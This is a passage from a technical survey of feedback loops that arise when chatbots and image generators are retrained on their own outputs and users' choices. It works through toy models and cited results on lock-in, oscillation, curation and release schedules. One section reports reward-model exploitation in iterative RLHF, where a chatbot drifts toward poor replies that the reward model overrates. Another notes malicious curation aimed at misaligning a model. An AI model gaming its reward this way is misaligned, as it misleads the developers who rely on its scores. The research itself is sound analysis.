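| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.600, 0.550, 0.525, 0.512, 0.506 | Returns to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.600, 0.731, 0.910, 0.984, 0.992 | Locks in near 0.993 |
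| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.600, 0.450, 0.525, 0.488, 0.506 | Oscillates, then settles at 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.600, 0.269, 0.910, 0.016, 0.992 | Flips between about 0.993 and 0.007 |

If the second loop starts at 0.4 instead of 0.6, it locks in near 0.007. The same users, reward and penalty can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always agrees or one that almost never does, depending on the first release. The behavior changes from settling to locking in or flipping when τ is a quarter of the size of k.

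A locked-in loop looks very stable. Near p = 0.993, changes in the log-odds barely affect p, and the release multiplier is only 0.07, so small disturbances would disappear within one or two releases. A developer who measured the feedback there would find it weak and would miss the strong feedback that moved p to that value.

The choice of reward model also affects whether the loop is stable. Meta's formula, the usual one, sets the difference in reward to log(q/(1−q)) instead of IPO's q − 0.5. With k = 1, this difference equals x, so the next log-odds are x/τ. At τ = 0.5, the log-odds double with every release, and p rises from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. With IPO's reward and the same users and penalty, p returned to 0.5.

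Users may also have a stable preference that exposure only partly overrides. Suppose 60% of them prefer the critical reply when they have seen both equally often, so q = 0.4 + k(p − 0.5), and let k be 0.8 and τ be 0.1. A chatbot that starts at p = 0.6 becomes almost entirely critical, which matches their stable preference. But one that starts at 0.85 settles at 0.90, where 72% of users prefer the agreeable reply. Its ratings would then look like evidence that it was serving users well, even though most of them would prefer the critical reply if they had seen both equally often.

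### Oscillation and collapse with fixed tastes

Chen and colleagues keep preferences fixed and use each model's replies in the next round of comparisons. They also let the developer update the reference model between rounds. They prove that for some settings the loop oscillates indefinitely when preferences are cyclic, meaning that no reply beats all the others.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every individual has a consistent ranking. Suppose users prefer short replies to detailed ones, detailed replies to friendly ones, and friendly replies to short ones, each in 80% of comparisons. Take an evenly balanced reference model, τ = 0.1, and a chatbot that starts by giving short replies half the time and the other two kinds a quarter each. After four rounds, 80% of its replies are short. In the next round 91% are friendly, because most comparisons are now against short replies,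 which friendly ones usually beat. The round after, 90% are detailed. An even mixture of the three would be stable, but the loop moves away from it. If τ were above about 0.17, the loop would move toward the mixture instead.

If preferences follow a consistent ranking, the risk is that the model collapses onto the top reply. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if each reply beats lower-ranked opponents by at least as much as it beats closer ones. Under a further condition, they show that drawing comparisons more often from the best replies widens the gaps between these replies in the trained model, because comparisons with poor replies do little to distinguish good ones. Suppose reply A beats reply B in 60% of comparisons, while A beats a poor reply C in 95% and B beats C in 93%. If all three appear equally often, A's average chance of winning is about 7 percentage points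 higher than B's. Once C has almost disappeared from the comparisons, the lead is about 10 points.

A moving reference model removes the limit on this process. With a fixed reference and a constant 60% preference for the agreeable reply, a penalty of τ = 0.1 stops the chatbot at 73% agreeable, however many times the developer repeats the procedure. If each release becomes the next reference, x rises by 1 every time, and p passes 99% after five releases. A stronger penalty only slows the rise. With τ = 1, p takes 46 releases to pass 99%. Chen and colleagues also find settings that guarantee convergence, and they report similar behaviour for Direct Preference Optimization, another common method, which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons.

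### Retraining on the replies that users choose

A retraining loop can optimise users' preferences without a reward model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that offer several pictures for each request. The user picks one, and only the chosen pictures enter the next training set. This selection by users or raters is called curation.

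In their model, the generator produces K candidates, and the user chooses candidate y with probability proportional to e^{r(y)}. The next generator imitates the chosen candidates exactly. With two candidates and two kinds of reply, this gives

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q,$$

since the agreeable reply wins whenever both candidates are agreeable, and with probability q when they differ. Let q again be fixed at 0.6. Starting from an even mix, the agreeable share is 55% after one round, 60% after two, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. The loop turns a mild preference into near-certainty, although training only ever imitates and users' tastes stay the same.

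Ferbach and colleagues prove this in general for rewards with an upper limit r*, assuming unlimited data and a generator that can represent any distribution. Each round raises the average of eʳ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r^*}}.$$

The increase stops only when all remaining outputs have the same reward, so the loop ends with only the best-rated outputs. If the first generator gave some probability to the best outputs, later generators approach the first one's distribution restricted to those outputs. Variety therefore survives only among outputs that users rate equally highly. The final generator is performatively stable, but the loop reaches it through runaway feedback.

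They also find that curation is closely connected to reinforcement learning. When the number of candidates is very large, t rounds of curation produce the same generator as a single round of reward maximisation with penalty weight τ = 1/t. The effective penalty therefore weakens with every round, even though the developer never sets one. This is the same effect as a moving reference model, because each generator becomes the starting point for the next.

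The experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but some classes were easier to classify than others, and the classes' shares of the images became increasingly unequal. Chatbot raters who reward clarity could similarly reduce the share of replies on subjects that are hard to explain clearly, even if the raters have no bias against those subjects.

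Chatbot users usually see one reply instead of four, so these results do not apply directly to thumbs-up ratings. They are closer to Meta's imitation step, which uses an automatic score to choose replies. That loop would favour whatever the score rewards, whether it reflects a real preference or a consistent error in the score.

### How much outside data selection requires

Mixing in data from outside the loop can stop this collapse. By Hardt's formula for mixtures, even a small, constant share is enough if there is no selection and every fit is exact. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of loop when the model can't represent the real distribution perfectly.

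Bertrand and colleagues require the training objective to be strongly curved only near the best model, and the first model to start nearby. Each round continues training from the previous model, as in fine-tuning. The loop then returns to the best model if a large enough share of the data is real. When the best model matches the real data almost perfectly, their condition allows just under one synthetic example for every two real ones, and a worse match lowers the limit. Ferbach and colleagues later extended the result to any proportion of synthetic data, provided the match is close enough. Bertrand and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian model's spread shrinks to zero when there is no real data and samples are finite, though more slowly with larger samples.

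The local assumption is much weaker than the strong convexity the original theorem requires, but the earlier two-parameter network still doesn't satisfy it, because its loss is flat in one direction even at the minimum.

Selection also changes where the loop settles. The best fit to the real data is no longer stable, because users' choices move the next model away from it. If 10% of each training set comes from a fixed, evenly balanced source and the rest from the two-candidate choices with q = 0.6, the agreeable share settles at 79% instead of approaching 100%. With 50% from the fixed source, it settles at 55%.

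Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the outside source if curated data make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of candidates users choose from. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that under the same condition the loop also converges, at a steady rate, to a single stable distribution. The condition becomes stricter as K grows. More than half the data must come from outside when there are two candidates, and more than three quarters when there are four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with only 10% outside data also converges.

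Zhao and colleagues model disagreement among raters by adding random noise to each candidate's reward. Without outside data, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest average appeal, so disagreement does not preserve variety. A tiny change in the rewards can also completely change the result. Two equally popular replies keep their shares, but if one has an advantage of 0.01 and there are many candidates, its log-odds rise by 0.01 per round until it dominates. Reaching 99% from an even start would take about 460 rounds, so the instability could matter little over a realistic number of releases. With enough outside data, small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the result.

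The noise on each candidate is independent of the noise on the others, even if the candidates are very similar. Independent noise fits unpredictable raters better than it fits two groups with firm and opposite tastes. If both groups use a chatbot, the replies that the smaller group prefers might still disappear.

Outside data also does not make ratings trustworthy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines malicious users who choose outputs to misalign the model. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adding a limited amount of real data moved the outputs closer to the real distribution but did not defend the model against the attack.

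### Tastes that follow the model

The curation results above keep the reward fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it change as users are exposed to the model's outputs. They describe each output by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users' tastes by a matching list of weights. After every round, the weights move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. This corresponds to a positive k in the two-reply example, except that users' tastes also depend on what they were in the previous round.

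If the training data consist only of users' choices, any output can be an end point, where the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it perfectly. Wei and colleagues prove that when no other output has the same features, a model and tastes that start close enough to such a point will converge to it. They call this "winner lock-in". These end points resemble the two near 0.993 and 0.007, except that there is one for each possible output.

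Enough outside data gives a single end point for all starting conditions. If c is the curated share of each training set, their guarantee requires

$$c\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2h}(2+e^{2h}),\qquad L_w=2he^{4h},$$

where h measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs. L_p limits how much a change in the model affects the chosen data, and L_w does the same for a change in tastes. At h = 1, where users pick the best possible output over the worst 88% of the time, curated data may make up at most 0.28% of the training set. At h = 5, the value in their main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion.

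These limits come from worst-case estimates, and the experiments show how loose they are. On CIFAR-10 with h = 5, a training set with 10% curated images kept the ten classes close to equal for all 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. With only curated images, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when users initially preferred them, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats.

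The collapse is weak evidence that changing tastes had an effect. Users already preferred the winning class at the start, so Ferbach and colleagues' theorem for fixed tastes would predict the same winner. Tastes also moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round, so the initial weights still made up over four fifths of users' tastes after 20 rounds. A better test would start with nearly balanced tastes and a slightly unbalanced model, and check whether the model's imbalance determines which class wins.

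Wei and colleagues also ask which outside data a developer should add. They set a minimum share of 8% for each of four image classes and made images from those classes expensive to collect. Outside data with equal numbers of all ten classes missed the target when it made up half of each training set, but met it at 80%, for a total cost of 65,600 units. A mixture designed to favour the four classes met the target with 33% outside data, at a cost of 44,043 units. For a chatbot, this suggests collecting outside examples of behaviours that users' choices tend to remove, such as polite disagreement, instead of adding more general text.

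In their main model, users always grow to like what they see, so the model has no case that corresponds to a negative k. The result therefore cannot rule out oscillation when users tire of a style.

### Several models that learn from one another

Chatbots may also train on replies that other chatbots wrote and other people chose. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on mixtures of real data, each other's outputs and outputs that users selected. It keeps the original theorem's assumptions of strong convexity, smoothness and limited sensitivity, but measures how far each model's data move when either model changes.

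If both models have the same ratio ρ, the condition that guarantees convergence simplifies to 3ρ/(1−ρ) < 1, or ρ < ¼, whereas a single model only needs ρ < 1. The two-model condition is stricter partly because it covers every order in which the developers might update their models. A large enough share of real data in both training sets also guarantees convergence, because it makes the data less sensitive to the models.

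Training can converge without selection having the intended effect. More curation raises the reward for a single model, but Zhang and colleagues show that with two models it can have less effect or lower the reward at the stable point. Suppose one model writes captions for pictures and another draws pictures from captions. If users of the first choose more dramatic captions, the second may learn to draw more dramatic pictures. Those pictures then become training data for the captioning model and may leave it worse at describing ordinary scenes. The developer would see a stable system and might respond to the poor results by collecting more user choices, which would make the results worse.

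### Reward models that chatbots learn to exploit

In the results above, the chatbot was trained on a reward that accurately described users' choices. But a fitted reward model has errors, and reinforcement learning moves the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrates. Developers try to fix this by collecting ratings of the new replies, refitting the reward model and training again, a procedure often called iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this procedure can systematically lead to poor replies that receive high scores, which they call alignment collapse.

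The fitted reward is the true value of a reply plus an error. Training increases the sum without separating the two, so the chatbot moves partly towards replies with large positive errors. The next round of ratings corrects those errors, but by then the chatbot has moved to other replies for which the reward model has little data. If this continues, each round of ratings corrects only the errors from the previous round.

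Their analysis treats the chatbot and the reward model as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes its best response. The chatbot leads by producing replies, and the reward model follows by fitting their ratings. If J is the chatbot's objective and φ*(θ) is the reward model fitted to the ratings of model θ, the full gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}.$$

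Ordinary training follows only the first term, which holds the reward model fixed. It ignores the second, which describes how current replies will change future rewards. Retraining in performative prediction omits the same kind of term, so it leads to stable models instead of optimal ones.

To derive this formula, Gauthier and colleagues assume that the objective and losses are smooth and that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the missing term to the chatbot's reward. If the reward model is fitted with squared error, the correction for a reply y is proportional to

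$$-\,(r(y)-U(y))\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2,$$

where U(y) is the reply's true value. It lowers the score of replies that the reward model overrates and raises the score of those it underrates. The correction is largest where one new rating would change the reward model most.

In a simulation where the chatbot's action was a list of ten numbers and the true value was known, ordinary training first improved and then drifted away from the best action, while the corrected version reached it. Both used a small neural network as the reward model, fitted to the 50 most recent samples. Enlarging each of the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the drift without any correction. Fitting the network to the 500 most recent samples did not reliably help, but fitting it to all past samples brought ordinary training close to the best action. These simpler remedies are encouraging,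 although no reward model could be large enough to represent every user's judgement of every possible reply.

Gauthier and colleagues also checked the convexity assumption at 81 points during this simulation, and it failed at every one. A reward model can satisfy the assumption more easily if the developer trains only its last layer, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their language-model experiment. The usual loss for comparisons is then convex in the trained parameters, and a small penalty on their size makes it strongly convex. But freezing the other layers limits what the reward model can learn, and in the simulation a limited reward model was the main cause of collapse.

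The language-model experiment trained a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters for 500 rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote eight short replies to one prompt and was then trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences in place of people, based on the probability it assigned to each reply. Another language model then compared the trained chatbots' answers to 817 questions that tend to draw common falsehoods from people and models.

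The corrected chatbot won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, its correction used the frozen model's preferences to identify overrated replies, and a real developer can't see users' true judgements in this way. A practical version, which estimates the errors from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update, won 55%, a small advantage given that 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. All the comparisons were between trained chatbots, so they don't show that ordinary training had made the original chatbot worse.

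The practical version also assumes that when a reply's score rises, the reward model had underrated it. This is reasonable when true preferences are fixed, as they were in these experiments. But if users of a deployed chatbot come to like what they see, the scores of common replies rise because of exposure, and the correction would give those replies an extra bonus. In the two-reply example with k = 1 and τ = 0.1, this would make the chatbot lock in faster.

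## Release cadence, update size and delay

A developer can choose how often to release a new version of a chatbot and how far each version moves from the last, though not how strongly users react. The recursion θ′ = 1 + bθ leaves out release frequency because it assumes that users have finished reacting by the time the developer retrains. If users react gradually, the interval between releases determines how much of their reaction enters the next training set. It also determines how much data the developer collects and how much the outside world changes, and these effects may favour different intervals.

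### A toy model with gradual users

The numbers in this toy model are invented. Let θ be how elaborate the chatbot's replies are, and let u be how elaborate users currently want them to be. If θ stayed fixed, u would settle at a + bθ. At each step, u moves a fraction κ = 0.2 of the way to that value. Brown and colleagues use this kind of response as one of their examples. Every n steps, the developer releases a new model with θ set to the current u.

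Let w now stand for the fraction of the gap that users close between two releases, which is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Since u equals θ at the moment of a release, the next model is

$$\theta' = (1-w)\,\theta + w\,(a+b\theta),$$

and the release multiplier is

$$m = 1 - w(1-b).$$

The table compares three feedback coefficients. Distances are from the stable value a/(1−b), as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Steps between releases, n | m for b = −1.5 | Distance after ten steps | m for b = 0.5 | Distance after ten steps | m for b = 1.2 | Distance after ten steps |
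|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.42 |
| 5 | −0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 10 | −1.23 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With b = −1.5, users strongly tire of whatever they get. If a = 1, the stable value is 0.4. A developer who starts at θ = 1 and releases at every step gets 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and so on. One who releases every ten steps gets 1, −0.34, 1.31, and ever larger swings. With frequent releases, each model is trained on users who have only begun to change their minds, so each correction is small. After ten steps, users have almost fully reacted to the old model, so the new one overshoots 0.4 and ends up farther from it than the old one was. The values converge when releases are up to n = 7 steps apart and diverge from n = 8.

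Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier work in which separating the timescales of model updates and data shifts stabilises learning. In the toy model, this separation prevents overshoot only if the model changes faster than the users do. If users closed 90% of the gap in a single step, even a release at every step would give m = −1.25, so the developer would have to make smaller updates instead.

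When b = 1.2, m is above 1 at every interval. Releasing less often slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, because the model still feeds back into users' tastes, only fewer times. The distance doubles after about 18 steps if the developer releases at every step, and after about 42 if it releases every ten. When b = 0.5, the loop converges at any interval, and shorter intervals take fewer steps but more releases. Reducing the distance to 1% of its initial value takes 44 releases over 44 steps at n = 1, or 8 releases over 80 steps at n = 10.

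### Waiting for users to settle

It may seem safer to wait until users have finished reacting, because the developer then trains on data that reflect the current model's full effect. Brown and colleagues analyse both policies for data that depend on the deployed model and on the previous round's data, where a change in either moves the new data by at most ε times its size. Retraining every round then converges to a single stable pair, meaning a model and a data distribution that reproduce each other, if

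$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

In the delayed version, the developer keeps one model in place until the data have almost stopped changing, and only then retrains. The guarantee for this version requires ε < 1 and

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

If β = γ, ε must be below ½ for retraining every round and below ⅓ for the delayed version, so the condition for waiting is stricter. The left-hand side of the delayed condition is the total shift in the data once they settle. A change in the model moves the data by ε at first, then by another ε² through the previous data, then ε³, and these add up to ε/(1−ε). The factor of 2 is there because the developer stops waiting slightly before the data settle. If the developer waited until they settled completely, the condition would be ε/(1−ε) < γ/β, which rearranges to the condition for retraining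 every round, so waiting would still not extend the guarantee.

Brown and colleagues also study a population in which some groups hear about changes later than others. With three equal groups, one responds to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The developer can retrain every round or wait until all the groups have caught up. Both policies converge if ε < γ/β, but this is a worst-case condition and doesn't show how the policies differ when feedback is negative. In the linear example, retraining every round sets the next model to a plus b times the average of the last three, which converges for any b between −3 and 1. Waiting restores the original recursion, which converges only for b between −1 and 1. As in the toy model, the delay in users' responses damps oscillation, and waiting removes that damping.

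Brown and colleagues simulated a lender with three groups of applicants, who learned of model changes at different times. Delayed retraining converged in fewer retrainings when applicants' ability to change their features was low or moderate, but retraining every round converged in less time at every setting tried. When that ability was greatest, the lender's accuracy also rose much more slowly with delayed retraining. Delayed retraining only slightly narrowed the gap between the best-informed and worst-informed groups, though Brown and colleagues had expected it to be fairer to the group that learned of changes last. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group with retraining every round, and 2.09% more with delayed retraining. They see no clear advantage in either policy.

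### Predicting the settled response

A developer may be able to estimate where users will settle without waiting for them to do so. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes comparing recent releases to estimate how far the data move immediately when the model changes, and how much of the previous data carries over. Dividing the immediate response by one minus the carry-over gives the settled response. In the toy model with b = −1.5, the immediate response is −0.3 and the carry-over is 0.8, so the estimate is −0.3/0.2 = −1.5, the correct value of b. If the developer made a small error and put the carry-over at 0.85, the estimate would be −2.

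Izzo and colleagues use these estimates to look for the performatively optimal model instead of the stable one. In one simulation, the data took up to 64 steps to complete 99% of their adjustment, and the developer had only 50 deployments. Their method still came close to the best possible loss, while methods designed for data that respond instantly did worse as the adjustment slowed. In a simulated spam filter, their method found the optimal model in six deployments, while repeated gradient descent reached a stable model with a loss about 10% higher.

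The method assumes that the developer knows the general form of the data distribution, and it needs at least twice as many past deployments as the model has parameters. No language model could meet the deployment requirement directly. Izzo and colleagues note that people usually react to a simple summary, such as a credit score, and adapt the method to that case. A chatbot developer might try this for one or two measurable traits, such as length or agreeableness, if it were confident that users responded mainly to those.

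Whether a developer gains from steering users also depends on how long they have had to react. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, distinguish slow deployment, where people adapt to a model before the developer measures its error, from rapid deployment, where they do not. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecast moves that chance by 0.3 points for every point by which it differs from 70%. A forecast of 70% would be exactly right, but under slow deployment the forecast with the lowest squared error is 85%, because it raises the true chance to 74.5% and makes the event easier to predict. Under rapid deployment, a developer concerned with a single release does best by announcing 70%. A developer planning for two releases gains from steering even under rapid deployment, because the first forecast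 affects the people on whom the second will be tested.

### Releasing after one update or many

A longer interval between releases also brings more data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of using data points that arrive one at a time. Greedy deployment updates the model after every data point and releases it immediately. Lazy deployment makes many updates on data from the same released model before releasing the next one. Both converge to the stable model if the original theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, holds and the gradient noise is bounded.

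Lazy deployment can require far fewer releases than greedy deployment, in exchange for moderately more data. To reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 releases and 10,000 data points. Under lazy deployment, a developer that collects k² data points after the kth release needs about 100 releases and a million data points. If it collects k⁴, it needs about ten releases and 100,000 data points. These figures leave out constants and a small correction to the exponents, so they are useful only for comparison.

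The better choice also depends on the strength of the feedback. For greedy deployment, the curvature γ in the usual convergence rate becomes γ − εβ. This hardly matters when feedback is weak, but near the limit the target moves almost as fast as the model approaches it, so each step makes little net progress. Between releases, lazy deployment approaches the best fit to the current data at a speed that does not depend on ε. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the mean of simulated data that shifted with the estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. In the lending simulator, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did clearly better at ε = 100, which is far outside the range of the guarantee.

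This differs from the toy model, where frequent releases counteracted strong negative feedback, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the data respond fully as soon as the model changes. Under that assumption, waiting reduces sampling noise without giving users more time to overshoot. The toy model has no sampling noise, so waiting changes only how far users have moved. For common requests, a chatbot that logs millions of conversations between releases is probably closer to the toy model. For rare requests, a log may contain only a handful of examples, so the benefit of more data could still be decisive.

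### Outside drift between releases

News, seasons and rival products change the data whether or not the developer releases anything. Lee and Zrnic also bound how far such drift moves the stable model from one round to the next. If β = γ and the share s of outside data stays constant, each unit of outside drift moves the stable model by at most

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With s = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, one unit of drift can move the stable model by 0.57 units. With ε = 1.5, retraining still converges because of the outside data, but the same drift can move the stable model by four units. A loop that barely converges can therefore greatly amplify ordinary changes in the world.

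Their bound on the total loss from lagging behind grows with how far the stable model moves in total. In an experiment with data on 30,000 credit-card holders, they added a second group of people who did not react to the model. When that group's average features changed at random every round, retraining lagged less if the group's share of the data fell quickly. When the features stayed fixed, the reverse was true, and a large, lasting share worked best.

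Lee and Zrnic count rounds instead of months, so they do not directly compare fast and slow schedules. But if the outside world changes steadily, doubling the interval between releases doubles the drift per round. Suppose *b* = 0.5 in the toy model and a steady rise in *a* moves the stable value up by one unit per step. With a release at every step, the chatbot ends up 10 units behind. With a release every ten steps, each new version is already 16 units behind when it appears and 26 behind when the next one replaces it.

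The first version's influence can fade even if the stable value keeps moving. Hardt proves that two sequences with different starting models converge to each other, however the signal changes, if the multiplier stays below some fixed limit under 1. Under that condition, drift makes the models lag behind the stable value but does not make the loop unstable.

### Smaller updates and the choice of reference model

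Instead of changing the interval, a developer can limit the size of each update. With squared loss and users who have fully adjusted, moving a fraction η of the way to the new best fit gives

$$m = 1-\eta(1-b).$$

This has the same form as the cadence formula, with η in place of w. If b is below 1, a small enough η always brings m between −1 and 1. If b is above 1, 1 − b is negative, so every positive η gives m > 1.

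Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove corresponding results for gradient descent in general. If ε < γ/β, repeated gradient descent converges with a suitable step size, as long as the stable model is not at the edge of the permitted range. Lee and Zrnic later removed that last requirement. This closes the gap between Perdomo and colleagues' guarantees for gradient descent and for exact retraining. If ε ≥ γ/β, gradient descent fails on some problems for every choice of step sizes. Even when convergence is guaranteed, the guaranteed rate can be slow. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, exact retraining halves the distance to the stable model each round, but the bound for gradient descent guarantees only a 5% reduction. At these rates, a hundredfold reduction takes 90 rounds instead of 7.

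Developers often limit updates with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let the penalty be δ times the squared distance from the reference. If the reference is the previous release, the multiplier is

$$m_{\text{previous}} = \frac{b+\delta}{1+\delta},$$

which is the partial update above with η = 1/(1+δ). If the reference never changes, the calculation is the same as for Hardt's penalty towards zero, and the multiplier is

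$$m_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{b}{1+\delta}.$$

| b | δ | m with the previous release as reference | m with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.4 | −0.79 | −1.07 |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1.03 | 0.20 |

Against overshoot, the previous release is the better reference. It needs a weaker penalty and leaves the stable value at a/(1−b). Against runaway it fails at any strength, because the reference moves along with the model. A fixed reference stops the runaway once δ exceeds b − 1, but it changes where the loop settles. If r is the reference model's own value of θ, the new stable value is

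$$\frac{a+\delta r}{1+\delta-b}.$$

With a = 1, b = 1.2 and a penalty of δ = 0.5, the final model's value is 3.33 when the reference r is 0 and 5 when r is 1. A one-unit error in the reference therefore shifts the final model by 1.67 units, compared with 1.04 units at δ = 5. A developer who relies on a fixed reference to contain strong feedback should therefore set the penalty well above the minimum and choose the reference carefully.

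Updating the reference only occasionally does not avoid the problem. Suppose the developer waits until the loop has settled and then makes the settled model the new reference. Each replacement multiplies the reference's distance from a/(1−b) by δ/(1+δ−b), which is above 1 whenever b is above 1. The references therefore diverge, even though the loop settles after each replacement. With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the factor is again 1.67.

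Reward-based training also behaves differently with a fixed reference than with a moving one. In the earlier example with two replies, where k measures how far exposure changes users' preferences and τ is the strength of the penalty, the multiplier near an even mix was k/(4τ) with a fixed reference. If each release becomes the next reference, it is 1 + k/(4τ). When users come to like what they see (k = 1), a fixed reference keeps the mix even for any τ above 0.25, but a moving reference does not keep it even for any τ. Under squared loss, a chatbot with a moving reference stops changing once it matches the data, whereas the reward-trained one in the earlier example kept shifting toward one reply even when users' preferences were fixed.

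### Effects of linearity and the training window

The exact thresholds hold only when the feedback is linear. Where probabilities are bounded, b varies with the model's current behaviour, so the formulas describe only small movements around a particular point. The different effects on overshoot and runaway still appear in the two-reply example. With τ = 0.1 and users who tire of common replies (k = −1), full updates ended up alternating between 99.3% and 0.7% agreeable. If the developer instead moves the log-odds halfway to the new best fit each time, the agreeable share goes 60%, 43%, 55%, 46%, 53% and eventually settles at an even mix.

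With k = 1, halfway updates give 60%, 67%, 77%, 87%, 94%, and the model still settles near 99.3%. Partial updates can only delay reaching an end point like this, not remove it, because an update doesn't change a model that already equals its best fit.

The toy model also assumes that the developer trains only on users' tastes at the moment of release. If each new model instead fits the average of everything logged since the last release, early conversations, in which users have barely reacted, dampen the effect of later ones. With b = −1.5 and a release every ten steps, the oscillation then shrinks by roughly 40% per release instead of growing. The loop still converges at an interval of 20 steps, but not at 30. The finding that infrequent releases cause overshoot therefore holds over a much narrower range of intervals for a developer who uses the whole log. At b = 1.2, the loop still runs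 away, with a multiplier of 1.14 instead of 1.18 at ten steps.

If each model is trained on the entire history, with every past log weighted equally, and users adjust fully between releases, the kth update moves the model only 1/k of the way to the latest best fit. Any b below 1 then gives convergence, even if it is large and negative. With b = 1.2, the distance from the stable value grows roughly as k^0.2, so it takes 32 times as many releases to double it. But a model trained this way adapts more and more slowly to changes in the outside world. If there is no feedback and the right value rises by one unit per release, the model is about 18 units behind after 36 releases, and the gap keeps growing.

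## Experiments that retrain language models over several rounds

The recursions so far predict whether a loop settles, oscillates or diverges, but mostly for invented users and models with one or two parameters. Several research groups have retrained real language models over several rounds and measured how the models' behaviour changed. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, most of the loops last three to twelve rounds, and simple rules or other models simulate the users.

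### When one group of users sends fewer requests

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the familiar worry that badly served users supply less data for the next version of a model. In the paper's general algorithm, the developer tests each model on two groups and uses the scores to set each group's share of the next round's prompts. The model answers those prompts, and its answers become the next training set.

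In the experiments, however, the shares follow a fixed schedule and do not depend on the scores. The main task is to continue news articles. Left-leaning articles, which represent the badly served group, fall from 40% of the prompts to 22% over three rounds. Because the model does not affect this change, it is an outside drift in the terms used earlier. The only feedback is that each model is trained on text that the previous one wrote.

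Each round used 5,000 articles. To measure bias, the researchers had each model continue 1,000 test articles, half from each side, and counted how many continuations a separate classifier labelled right-leaning. A neutral model would score about 50%. They compared fine-tuning the original base model every round with continuing from the last release. As a control, they repeated both with human-written continuations and the same changing mix. The table gives the right-leaning share for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

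| Training scheme | Text in the training set | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from last release | Model-written | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Restart from base model | Model-written | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Continue from last release | Human-written | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Restart from base model | Human-written | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

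The bias grew much faster on model-written text, but the growth slowed. When training continued from the last release, the share rose by 7.4, then 4.9, then 3.2 points, each increase about two-thirds of the one before. If that pattern held, the share would settle near 78%. When training restarted from the base model, the share barely moved in the third round. Neither sequence suggests that the bias would keep growing unchecked. But the mix of prompts changed every round, which can distort such an estimate, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points from the test articles alone. There is also no estimate of how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

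Wang and colleagues conclude that the changing mix speeds up the growth of bias, especially when training continues from the last release. One of their controls casts doubt on this. With Llama 2 7B, an older model, the right-leaning share after three rounds was 70.6% in an ordinary loop that used the same prompts every round and 74.0% with the changing mix. But it was 74.6% when the mix stayed constant and only the prompts were new, so new prompts alone seem enough to explain the difference.

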